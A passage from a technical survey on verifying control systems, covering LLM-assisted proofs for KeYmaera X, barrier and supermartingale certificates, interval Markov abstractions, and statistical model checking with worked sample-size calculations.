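Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X reports where it fails, and GPT-5 summarises the lessons so far before trying again. It proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically, but only two without the summaries. A human expert had taken three days to prove one of the five, the cooling system of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 needed less than 50 minutes and 7 dollars in each of two batches of runs.

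Another case concerns a forest with x prey and y predators:

x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy

A forest department may add animals at intervals of unpredictable length and must keep both populations above a minimum. The proof uses the equilibrium x = g/d, y = a/b, at which neither population changes, so if the department tops up both populations to these values, the length of the next interval does not matter. The invariant is that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium value.

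The same system also searched for control envelopes, including the starting conditions under which they work, and found them for four of the five cases within a budget of 10 dollars each. None of the cases involves a neural network, but the method of Teuber and colleagues requires a verified envelope as input.

Barrier certificates also suit this approach, since a candidate is a formula. *BarrierBench* (2025) paired a language model with a logic solver, and *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tuned a model to write certificates without a fixed template. Cao and colleagues added Lean, a general-purpose theorem prover, for conditions that solvers cannot settle. In the two-variable example above, solvers confirmed the conditions on the initial and unsafe states but exceeded the 30-second limit on the rate-of-change condition, which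 contains a cosine. The language model proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt, using essentially the same argument as in the example.

Combining solvers with Lean verified 81 of 105 safety and stability problems, compared with 57 for solvers alone and 60 for Lean alone. Five earlier methods together support 51 of the problems and found certificates for 19. Only 11 of the 19 passed a check of the exact conditions, because some of the methods tolerate small violations or exclude a region around the equilibrium. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 but missed two that the earlier methods had solved. Its controllers are short formulas, so these figures do not apply to neural controllers.

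The other 24 problems remain open. The tool tries at most five candidates per problem in 40 minutes and then reports "search exhaustion", which does not distinguish an unsafe system from a safe one whose certificate is hard to find.

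## Calculating probability bounds for stochastic systems

Reachable sets and barrier certificates allow a disturbance to take any value within its bounds. If one extreme sequence of wind gusts ends in a crash, the system counts as unsafe, even if that sequence would occur only once in a billion flights. If the modeller knows the distribution of the disturbance, an algorithm can instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. The calculation covers all runs of the model, so the bound does not need a confidence level, unlike an estimate from simulated runs.

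### Where randomness enters

A stochastic hybrid system is a hybrid automaton in which some changes follow probability distributions. In their report on the stochastic category of ARCH-COMP, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe two self-driving cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides. Continuous random noise disturbs the cars' positions, which also jump by a tiny amount at random moments, on average once every two seconds. When one car notices the other, it switches to a new mode only after a random reaction time, most likely about 0.6 seconds. In other models the actuation is random, because a pilot or a motor does not always carry out the command.

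Many methods work in discrete time, where the next state depends on the current state, the command and a new random number w drawn at each step. If a model also contains nondeterministic choices, the probability of failure depends on how those choices are made, so it has a highest and a lowest value. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a robot has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The tool AMYTISS found a controller that succeeds with probability 0.81. When the model included a push of up to 0.5 units in either direction, with no probabilities assigned to it, the probability of success fell to 0.64.

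Replacing some of the randomness with nondeterministic choices can make a problem finite. Suppose that two machine parts, A and B, fail independently at random times uniformly distributed between 0 and 5 years. The probability that A fails first is 0.5 by symmetry, but an algorithm can bound it without using symmetry. It splits each range into two equally likely halves at 2.5 years and treats the exact time within each half as a nondeterministic choice. A fails in the early half and B in the late half with probability 0.25, and the reverse happens with the same probability. Otherwise, both fail in the same half, and either could fail first. The probability that A fails first is therefore between 0.25 and 0.75, and with ten intervals per part the bounds tighten to 0.45 and 0.55. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*,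 built a model checker on this principle for systems with random failure and repair times. The only earlier tool dedicated to their type of model relied on simulation and could not handle nondeterministic choices that affect the result.

### Dividing the state space into cells

For a plant with continuous variables, the same idea applies to the state. A Markov decision process is a finite model in which each state offers one or more actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. In an interval Markov decision process, each of these probabilities is only known to lie in a range. To build one for a closed loop, an algorithm proceeds as follows:

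1. Divide the safe region into cells, and treat everything outside it as one unsafe cell.
2. For each cell, enclose the commands that the controller can give there. For a neural controller, bound propagation can do this.
3. Enclose the states that the plant can reach in one step without noise.
4. For each possible next cell, compute the lowest and the highest probability that the noise carries the system into it, over all points of that enclosure.

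Suppose a system has one variable, x, whose next value is 0.5x + w, where w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. From x = 0.1, the next value is near 0.05 and almost certainly lies between 0 and 0.1. From x = 0.2, it is near 0.1 and falls below 0.1 half of the time. The probability of moving from the cell between 0.1 and 0.2 to the cell between 0 and 0.1 is therefore between 0.5 and 1, depending on the starting point. If the algorithm halves the starting cell, the range for the lower half narrows to between 0.994 and 1.

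To bound the probability of failure within N steps, the algorithm assigns 1 to the unsafe cell and 0 to all others, then updates every cell N times. Each update assumes the least favourable probabilities that the ranges permit. Suppose a cell has three possible successors:

| Next cell | Range of probability | Failure bound so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 |

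The minimum probabilities add up to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to A, the worst successor, which brings A to 0.6. The new bound is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21. Favouring the best successors instead gives a lower bound of 0.10, if the figures in the last column are lower bounds too.

The error arises because the finite model records which cell the state is in, but not where in the cell it is. Suppose the cruise controller's gap is closing at 2 metres per second, or 0.2 metres per control step, and the cells are 1 metre long. The real car needs five steps to cross a cell. In the finite model, the car could be at the edge of its cell at every step, so in the worst case the gap shrinks by a full metre each time. Over 50 steps it would shrink by 50 metres instead of 10, far more than the 26 metres or so of spare distance at the start. The upper bound on the probability of failure would then be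 1, which gives no information because it holds for any system.

Smaller cells reduce the error, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of five variables into 50 intervals, for example, produces 312.5 million cells. Abate describes a trade-off in which abstraction algorithms build either small models slowly or large ones quickly.

A variant that takes less computation calculates exact probabilities from one representative point per cell, but the analysis must then account for the error separately. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes intervals as taking more computation but working better for requirements without a time limit. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) obtained tighter bounds than ordinary intervals by also bounding the probability of landing anywhere in a group of cells.

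If the noise distribution is unknown, an algorithm can estimate the intervals for the transition probabilities from recorded runs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for systems with known linear dynamics. The dynamics determine which transitions are possible, so the data are needed only to estimate how probable they are. The resulting bound holds only at a certain confidence level, since the recorded runs may be unrepresentative.

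### Collision avoidance with an unreliable pilot

An early application to neural controllers was VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the competition, its pilot responds nondeterministically. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) assigned probabilities to the responses in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. In their model, the pilot reacts to an advisory to climb or descend with a one-second delay, and the aircraft has a 20 percent chance each second of accelerating in the wrong direction. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, each with probability one third. A failure occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

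The first stage determines which advisories are possible in each cell. The algorithm starts with a single cell for the whole input space and evaluates the network at its corners. If the advisories at the corners differ, it splits the cell. Otherwise, the network verifier ReluVal checks whether any point inside could produce a different advisory. Splitting stops when only one advisory is possible or the cell reaches a minimum size. This took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

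The second stage computes the probabilities. Each combination of accelerations leads from a cell to a small region that may overlap several cells, and the algorithm assigns the combination's whole probability to the worst of those cells. If several advisories are possible in a cell, the algorithm assumes the worst one. It splits a cell again if the neighbouring cells' bounds differ widely.

This second round of splitting turned out to be essential. For a simplified version, in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second, Katz and colleagues report these bounds on the probability of failure, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally:

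| Splitting in the second stage | Cells | Seconds | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Where bounds differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Where bounds differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Where bounds differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| The same, and where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The first two rows contain no information about the aircraft, although they use the same networks as the last row. A uniform grid would have needed 236 million cells.

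For the full problem, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605 for the worst starting point, where both aircraft are descending steeply and the one being encountered is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations gave somewhat lower probabilities, as they should if the bound is correct, and followed the same pattern. A 6 percent risk per encounter would be unacceptable in service, but the analysis deliberately assumes a poor pilot. It also exposed a mistake in how the networks had been generated.

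Katz and colleagues expect the method to work only for networks with few inputs, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The method could not handle a controller that takes camera images, for example.

Networks can also model the plant. In *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, ten Voorde (2024) trained networks to predict how a cart with a pendulum moves under each of several controllers. Ten Voorde then used bound propagation to enclose the predictions for each cell, and an interval Markov decision process to determine when to switch controllers. The guarantee applies to the learned model, and ten Voorde used experiments to assess how well it carries over to the original system.

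### Supermartingale certificates

Like a barrier certificate, a supermartingale certificate avoids cells by means of a function V that assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of V one step later is at most V + c, for some fixed c ≥ 0.

The probability of failure within N steps from the state x₀ is then at most

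V(x₀) + cN

To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it fails. The expected value of V starts at V(x₀) and grows by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most V(x₀) + cN. V is then at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the proportion of failed runs.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. If c = 0, V is a supermartingale and the bound V(x₀) holds for unlimited time. If c is positive, the sum of V and c times the number of remaining steps is a supermartingale.

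The one-variable system from above, whose next value is 0.5x + w, can serve as an example. Let it start at x₀ = 0.1, let all values outside [−1, 1] be unsafe, and try V = x². This is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe states. The noise has mean 0 and variance 0.01² = 0.0001, so the expected value of V one step later is

0.25x² + 0.0001

This is at most x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. For N = 100 steps, the bound is 0.1² + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.02.

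The true probability is far smaller. From anywhere in [−1, 1], the next value without noise is within 0.5 of zero, so leaving the interval takes noise of at least 50 standard deviations. A different V can give a tighter bound. With V = x⁴, a similar calculation gives about 0.0001. The step function that is 0 inside the interval and 1 outside also meets the conditions and gives a bound below 10^(−500). The step function works here because a single step from any safe state almost never leads outside. Most systems drift towards unsafe states over many steps, so V has to rise gradually along the way.

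With V = x², the bound reaches 1 after 9,900 steps. Some growth is unavoidable in this example because normally distributed noise is unbounded. At every step, the system has a tiny chance of leaving the interval, so it will eventually leave with probability 1.

### Neural networks as certificates

For complicated systems, V can be a neural network, which the learner-verifier loop trains and checks. V is harder to check than a deterministic barrier certificate, whose third condition only has to hold where B = 0. In discrete time, noise can make a run jump across any surface without landing on it, so the verifier has to check the third condition on every safe state. It also has to bound the average of V over the noise. It can do this by dividing the range of the noise into pieces, finding an upper bound for V on each piece, and weighting these bounds by the pieces' probabilities.

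*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists three ways to cover a continuous space: logic solvers, branch-and-bound, and a grid combined with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The third can be applied to V = x² from the example, where the expected change in V is 0.0001 − 0.75x² and its slope on [−1, 1] is never steeper than 1.5. If the grid points are 0.01 apart, every state is within 0.005 of one, so the expected change there can exceed the value at the grid point by at most 0.0075. The largest value on the grid is 0.0001, at x = 0. This proves the condition for c = 0.0076, which raises the bound for 100 steps from 0.02 to 0.77. Proving it for c = 0.0002, which gives a bound of 0.03, would take about 15,000 grid points. With four variables at the same spacing, it would take about 5 × 10¹⁶, so the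 number of points needed to check certificates this way still grows rapidly with dimension.

The paper's own method uses the same kind of grid but puts the certificate V on a logarithmic scale. Proving a failure probability of one in a million requires V to be a million times larger on the unsafe states than at the start, but its natural logarithm only has to rise by about 14. The network can therefore be much flatter and the grid coarser.

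In continuous time, the third condition concerns the expected rate of change of V. For one variable with drift f(x) and noise of strength σ, this rate is f(x)V′(x) + ½σ²V″(x), where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of V. The second term means noise raises the expected value of V wherever V curves upwards. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks for such systems to prove that a controller reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. A valid certificate with parameter β guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so proving 99.9 percent requires β = 1,000. According to the paper, existing neural controllers often fail to reach high probabilities. Engineers then have to retrain the controller with little guidance on what to change, so the paper also trains controllers and certificates together.

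Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a function that resembles a certificate while training a controller. This value function gives the total reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, it can be converted into a certificate for requirements that must hold with probability 1. Suppose a robot stays at its goal once it arrives and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent. The value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the result falls as the robot approaches the goal.

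The theorem assumes that the controller meets the requirement and, roughly, that the expected time to reach a rewarded state has an upper limit. A value function learned in practice is an approximation, so a verifier would still have to check the certificate's conditions. The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments used a small grid world with finitely many states, where solving a system of equations could give the value function.

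### The stochastic category of ARCH-COMP

The 2025 competition tested both methods, though on no neural controllers. The tool IntervalMDP.jl built interval models, chose a controller for each and computed a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the controller meets the requirement. The table shows averages over all cells:

| Benchmark | Variables | Cells | Lower bound | Distance to upper bound |
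|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that avoids an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 99.98% | 0.02 points |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 29% | 64 points |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 34% | 66 points |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 6% | 25 points |
| Building temperature, larger model | 7 | 4.9 million | almost 0 | over 99.99 points |

For the largest model, more than two hours of computation produced only the trivial probability bounds of 0 and 1. A vehicle model with seven variables took 31 hours and also gave a lower bound of 0. This happened because no grid cell lay entirely inside the target region, so the tool could not count any cell as having reached it.

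Memory was less of a problem. For the anaesthesia model, a complete table of transitions between 4,800 cells under each of three possible inputs would have 69 million entries. IntervalMDP.jl needed only 13 megabytes because it exploits the system's structure.

Reducing the number of variables first can help much more than refining the grid. The tool SySCoRe replaced the seven-variable building model with a two-variable one, and bounded how far and with what probability the two models can differ. It then used 9 million cells, finished in 71 seconds and guaranteed a probability of 0.973 from the best starting point. The two tools may not have solved quite the same problem, since the competition report mentions confusion about the correct equations for this model.

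PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, which an optimisation solver can do without a grid. PRoTECT took a tenth of a second to find a certificate that a room starting between 19.5 and 20 degrees stays between 17 and 23 degrees with probability at least 0.999. The competition report calls 0.999 the "confidence", but it is a lower bound on the probability of safety and involves no sampling.

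Another of PRoTECT's results cannot be right for the model as printed. It gives a probability of at least 0.75 that three variables, each starting between −10 and 10, stay between −10.1 and 10.1 for five steps. But if all three start at 10, the first reaches about 11 in one step, and the noise is far too weak to prevent that. The conditions on the certificate may have applied only between −11 and 11, a range that the run jumps past. A certificate has to be at least 1 on every unsafe state the system can jump to, including those beyond the modelled region.

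The *ARCH26* proceedings (EasyChair, 2026) contain no report on stochastic models. A related tool, StochasticBarrier.jl, took part in that year's category for systems with piecewise constant dynamics.

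## Statistical model checking: tests, estimates and sample sizes

Computed probability bounds tend to weaken as a model gains variables. Statistical model checking (SMC) needs neither a grid nor a certificate, because it runs the system many times and counts the failures:

1. Simulate. Draw a starting state and all random influences from their distributions, and run the closed loop. Repeat with fresh, independent draws.
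2. Monitor. Check each trace against the requirement and mark it as a pass or a failure.
3. Apply a statistical rule, which turns the counts into an estimate or a verdict with a stated confidence.

The number of runs depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on the number of states or the size of the neural network. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) put the limit of numerical methods at roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ states and mention an SMC analysis of a cell-signalling model with about 10⁴⁰ states. But SMC needs a probability distribution for every source of uncertainty, so nondeterministic choices require separate treatment.

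### Where the method comes from

In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons combined simulation with temporal logic and a statistical test. They studied systems whose events occur after random delays with arbitrary distributions, for which exact methods were impractical or did not exist. Their procedure takes a simulator and two error limits: α, the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a true property, and β, the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false one. Two years later, Hérault and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a run satisfies a property, using a number of runs calculated in advance.

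Sen and colleagues considered systems already in use, for which engineers have a fixed set of recorded traces and cannot generate more. Engineers therefore cannot choose the error limits in advance, so Sen and colleagues' algorithm instead reports a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the recordings if the rejected hypothesis were true. Younes improved this algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*.

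Younes also warns that discarding undecided traces from such data can bias a test. Suppose that a system enters a certain state within 100 time units with probability 0.63, and an engineer wants to know whether this probability is at least 0.9. All 100 recordings stop before time 50. By then, 39 of the traces have entered the state, and the other 61 are undecided. If the engineer discards the undecided traces, every remaining trace is a success, and the test accepts the false claim with a p-value of 0.016. With the undecided traces included, the data are inconclusive. Discarding simulations that run too slowly or crash can cause the same bias.

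### Estimating a probability

Suppose that n runs contain x failures, so the observed failure rate is x/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true rate is. Setting this expression equal to the permitted error probability δ gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a precision of ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number, while raising the confidence to 99 percent increases it only to 26,492.

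Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with known limits, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution, which applies because each run either passes or fails. If x runs fail, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that 9,701 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate to within ±0.01 at this confidence level, about half as many as Hoeffding's bound requires. This figure covers the worst case, in which about half of the runs fail. If failures are rare, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval.

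The calculation is especially simple when no run fails. If the failure rate is p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3 percent.

The textbook 95 percent confidence interval for a proportion approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. It extends 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to either side of the observed failure rate p̂. After 1,000 runs without a failure, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, which implies that the system can never fail. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, 1,000 runs would all succeed with probability 0.37, so the interval would miss the true rate at least 37 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The approximation is worst when there are few failures or none,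 which is the result engineers hope for in safety testing.

### Clean runs of the cruise controller

Suppose an engineer draws the cruise benchmark's starting positions and speeds from uniform distributions and wants to show that fewer than 0.1 percent of runs violate the requirement. For 95 percent confidence, this takes 2,995 runs with no violations, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. For 99 percent confidence, the threshold is 0.01 and it takes 4,603 runs.

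The claim holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. A controller that fails whenever the initial gap is below 79.1 metres would fail in 0.025 percent of these runs, so it has a 47 percent chance of completing 2,995 of them without failing. The claim would then be true for the uniform distribution but could be false in denser traffic. For the actual benchmark controller, the reachability tools took only seconds to rule out any such set of starting points. Sampling is more useful for systems that those tools cannot handle.

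The number of runs needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit is inversely proportional to that limit. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that a limit of one failure in a billion would require three billion clean runs. They propose sampling only the inputs that a logic solver cannot prove safe. In their example, a program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57 percent of the inputs in practice. The solver proves the rest safe, and each run on the remaining inputs is 176 times as informative.

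The DiSE tool works on integer programs, not differential equations. On 126 benchmark programs, it found the exact failure rate for 59. Plain sampling gave the better result on 62, but it used the Wilson interval, which is based on a normal approximation and can contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level.

### Testing against a threshold

Often the user only needs to know whether the probability of a safe run is high enough. To answer this, Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every run, the test determines whether to stop sampling.

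Suppose that a probability of at least 0.999 is good and one of at most 0.99 is bad. The test keeps track of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the true value is 0.99, divided by their probability if it is 0.999. The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10. If both error limits are 1 percent, the rule is:

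- Accept the system as good once the ratio is at most 0.01/0.99, or 1/99.
- Reject it as bad once the ratio is at least 99.
- Otherwise, simulate another run.

The test accepts the system if its first 508 runs all succeed. Each failure offsets about 254 successes, so a system that fails once in those runs needs 763 successes. The test rejects the system after two failures in the first three runs or three in the first 258. If the true probability of success is 0.999, the test takes about 670 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need about 1,160 runs and allow at most four failures.

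The range between 0.99 and 0.999 is called the indifference region because the user accepts either answer there. Acceptance therefore rules out a probability of 0.99 but does not establish 0.999. After 508 clean runs, the 99 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.9 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take the 4,603 clean runs calculated above, about nine times as many.

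Every test has some difficulty when the true probability is close to the threshold. de Boer, Reijsbergen and Scheinhardt (2015), in *Interactive comparison of hypothesis tests for statistical model checking*, classify tests by what can go wrong in this case. Wald's test may give a wrong answer more often than its error limits suggest. Tests that calculate a confidence interval from a fixed number of runs may end without an answer. A third class stays within its error limits at any true probability but may need very many runs, about 40,000 on average in one of their examples. None of the nine tools and tool versions they compared offered a test of this third class, and many offered only one of the other two classes, so users might not have known which risk they were taking.

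### Bayesian versions

Zuliani and colleagues treat the unknown probability p of a pass as a random quantity. A prior distribution describes what the user believes about p before the first run, and Bayes' theorem updates it after each one. They use Beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. After x passes in n runs, the estimate of p is

(x + a) / (n + a + b)

The prior acts like a record of a passes and b failures from earlier runs. With a = b = 1, all values of p are equally likely at the start. The algorithm keeps simulating until the probability that p lies within ε of the estimate, under the updated distribution, reaches the desired level.

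Their case study is a Simulink model of a fuel controller for a petrol engine. Three sensors fail at random times and recover after one second. The controller can compensate for one failed sensor, but it shuts down the engine if two fail at once. The requirement is that the fuel flow must not stay at zero for a full second at any time in the first 100 seconds. With the uniform prior, a precision of ±0.01 and 99 percent probability, the algorithm gave these results:

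| Average seconds between faults, for each sensor | Estimated probability of a pass | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | 227 |

Hoeffding's formula requires 26,492 runs in every case. (Zuliani and colleagues compare their results with 23,026, the number for a one-sided error.) The prior accounts for little of the reduction in runs. The estimate in the last row is 228/229, so all 227 runs passed, and the algorithm concluded that p is between 0.98 and 1. Without a prior, the exact binomial calculation needs 228 passing runs for the same conclusion. The algorithm needs fewer runs mainly because it uses the binomial distribution and stops early when the results are clear.

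A more specific prior can have a larger effect. When Zuliani and colleagues tested whether the probability in the second row is at least 0.9, a prior concentrated near the true value reduced the number of runs from 710 to 255. But they had obtained that prior by estimating the same probability beforehand, with simulations that the 255 runs do not include. In a safety assessment, a prior with a = 1,000 and b = 1 would have the same effect as adding 999 clean runs that nobody carried out to the uniform prior. A prior that gives a range of values zero probability excludes that range whatever the simulations show.

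The Bayesian test has no indifference region. It stops when the evidence for one answer outweighs the evidence for the other by a factor T, and Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong answer is then at most 1/T. They used T = 1,000. This bound holds on average over the prior, but not for every value of p. A system just above the threshold behaves almost the same as one just below it, so the test will give the wrong answer for at least one of them about half the time. The average can still be small because the prior gives little weight to values so close to the threshold.

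The longest test took 1,626 runs and more than an hour on a desktop computer. The statistical calculations took only about one second of that, so in practice simulation accounts for nearly all of SMC's running time.

### Looking at the results too early

Hoeffding's bound and the Clopper–Pearson interval assume that the user fixes the number of runs before seeing any results. Suppose an engineer plans 2,995 runs of the cruise controller, sees one failure and continues to 4,742 runs, the correct number for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. If there are no more failures, the engineer claims with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But if the rate is exactly 0.1 percent, this procedure leads to the false claim with probability 7.6 percent, not 5. Extending the test after more failures would increase the error further.

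It is the same mistake to recalculate an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The width depends on the observed rate, so an unrepresentative sample can make the interval both too narrow and wrong. In the simplest version, which uses the normal approximation, the width is zero after the first run, so the procedure stops immediately.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 SMC tools. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires, whatever the true value is. Of the eight tools that let the user specify the number of runs, five use a sound method to estimate probabilities in that setting, and three of those five use Hoeffding's bound. When the user specifies the precision instead, only two of ten tools use a sound method, and both use Hoeffding's bound.

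They also measured how much this matters in practice, on 44 benchmark problems that ask for an expected value, such as an average time or cost. They applied each fixed-size method 5,000 times to every problem, with 1,000 runs each time and a stated confidence of 95 percent, and tested the rule that stops at a narrow interval in the same way:

| Method | Problems with significantly too many errors | Lowest rate of correct intervals |
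|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t | 9 | 90.2% |
| Stopping when the interval is narrow enough | 16 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | 0 | 100% |

The normal approximation was correct 94.6 percent of the time on average, so many users would never notice a problem. Sound methods can also be slow. When Budde and colleagues specified the precision instead of the number of runs, Hoeffding's method exceeded the ten-minute time limit on 39 of the 44 problems.

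For probabilities, they recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the user specifies a precision, the tool should calculate the worst-case number of runs in advance, such as the 9,701 above. Alternatively, it can allocate part of the permitted error to a rough estimate, then calculate from that estimate how many more runs it needs. They implemented their recommendations in a tool called modes. The survey covers the tool versions and documentation available in 2024, so other tools may have improved since.

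### Methods that allow continuous monitoring

Other methods remain valid however often the user looks at the results, and many of them use e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. This definition is useful because, as the paper also shows, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α when the hypothesis is true.

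Wald's likelihood ratio is an example. If the true probability of a pass is 0.999, the expected factor by which one run multiplies the ratio is

0.999 × (0.99/0.999) + 0.001 × 10 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The ratio is therefore a supermartingale, like the certificates in the previous section. The argument that bounds the probability of a run ever becoming unsafe also bounds the probability of the test ever rejecting a true hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the ratio has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, so the user may check it after every run and stop at any time.

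One can run such a test for every possible value of the probability and keep the values that no test has rejected so far. These values form an interval, and the intervals for successive numbers of runs form a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a confidence sequence as intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value simultaneously. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with that confidence only for one number of runs chosen in advance.

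*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to finite models with unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms for such models usually estimate the probabilities from samples, compute bounds on the result, and collect more samples if the bounds are too wide. Most earlier algorithms reused the full permitted error δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. If such a procedure runs long enough, it will almost certainly produce an interval that excludes the true value.

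An older remedy gives each round a smaller share of δ, such as δ/2, δ/4, then δ/8, so the total never exceeds δ. This is sound but wasteful, because it doesn't account for later rounds reusing earlier samples. Kueffner and colleagues used confidence sequences and a better way of combining sampling with computation, and needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

### Quantiles and tail risk

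A failure probability does not measure how severe the failures are or how close the successful runs came to failing. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, extend SMC to such questions with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For each run, the monitor records a number instead of a pass or a failure. Let F(x) be the true probability that this number is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the observed proportion. With confidence 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

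Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

for all values of x at once. This is Hoeffding's formula solved for the precision, but a single set of runs now covers every threshold.

For the cruise controller, the number could be the smallest margin in the run, where the margin is the actual gap minus the required one. With 3,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, Δ is about 0.025, so the 5 percent quantile (the margin that 5 percent of runs do not exceed) lies between the observed 2.5 and 7.5 percent quantiles. The same runs give no lower limit for the 1 percent quantile, because Δ is larger than 0.01. Reducing Δ to 0.01 takes 18,445 runs.

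The same band also bounds the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a given proportion of the lowest results. One example in the 2025 paper is a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, in which the number of draws varies from run to run. The bounds on the average over the lowest 30 percent of results were 4.56 and 10.14 draws with 100 runs, and narrowed to 7.28 and 9.21 with 1,000 runs.

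For the ordinary average, the tool could give only a lower limit, because a run can contain any number of draws. Very rare, very large values can dominate an average. In another model, from the 2024 paper, one such value has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With 500 runs, the normal approximation's 95 percent interval contained the true average only 39 percent of the time, which is about the probability of seeing the rare value at least once in those runs.

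Estimating a quantile does not require an upper limit on the measured values, but more runs do not always narrow the interval. If half of all runs give 1 and the other half give 2, the median under the definition above is 1. But no sound method can lower the interval's upper end to 1, because a tiny change in the probabilities would make the median 2.

### Requirements without a time limit

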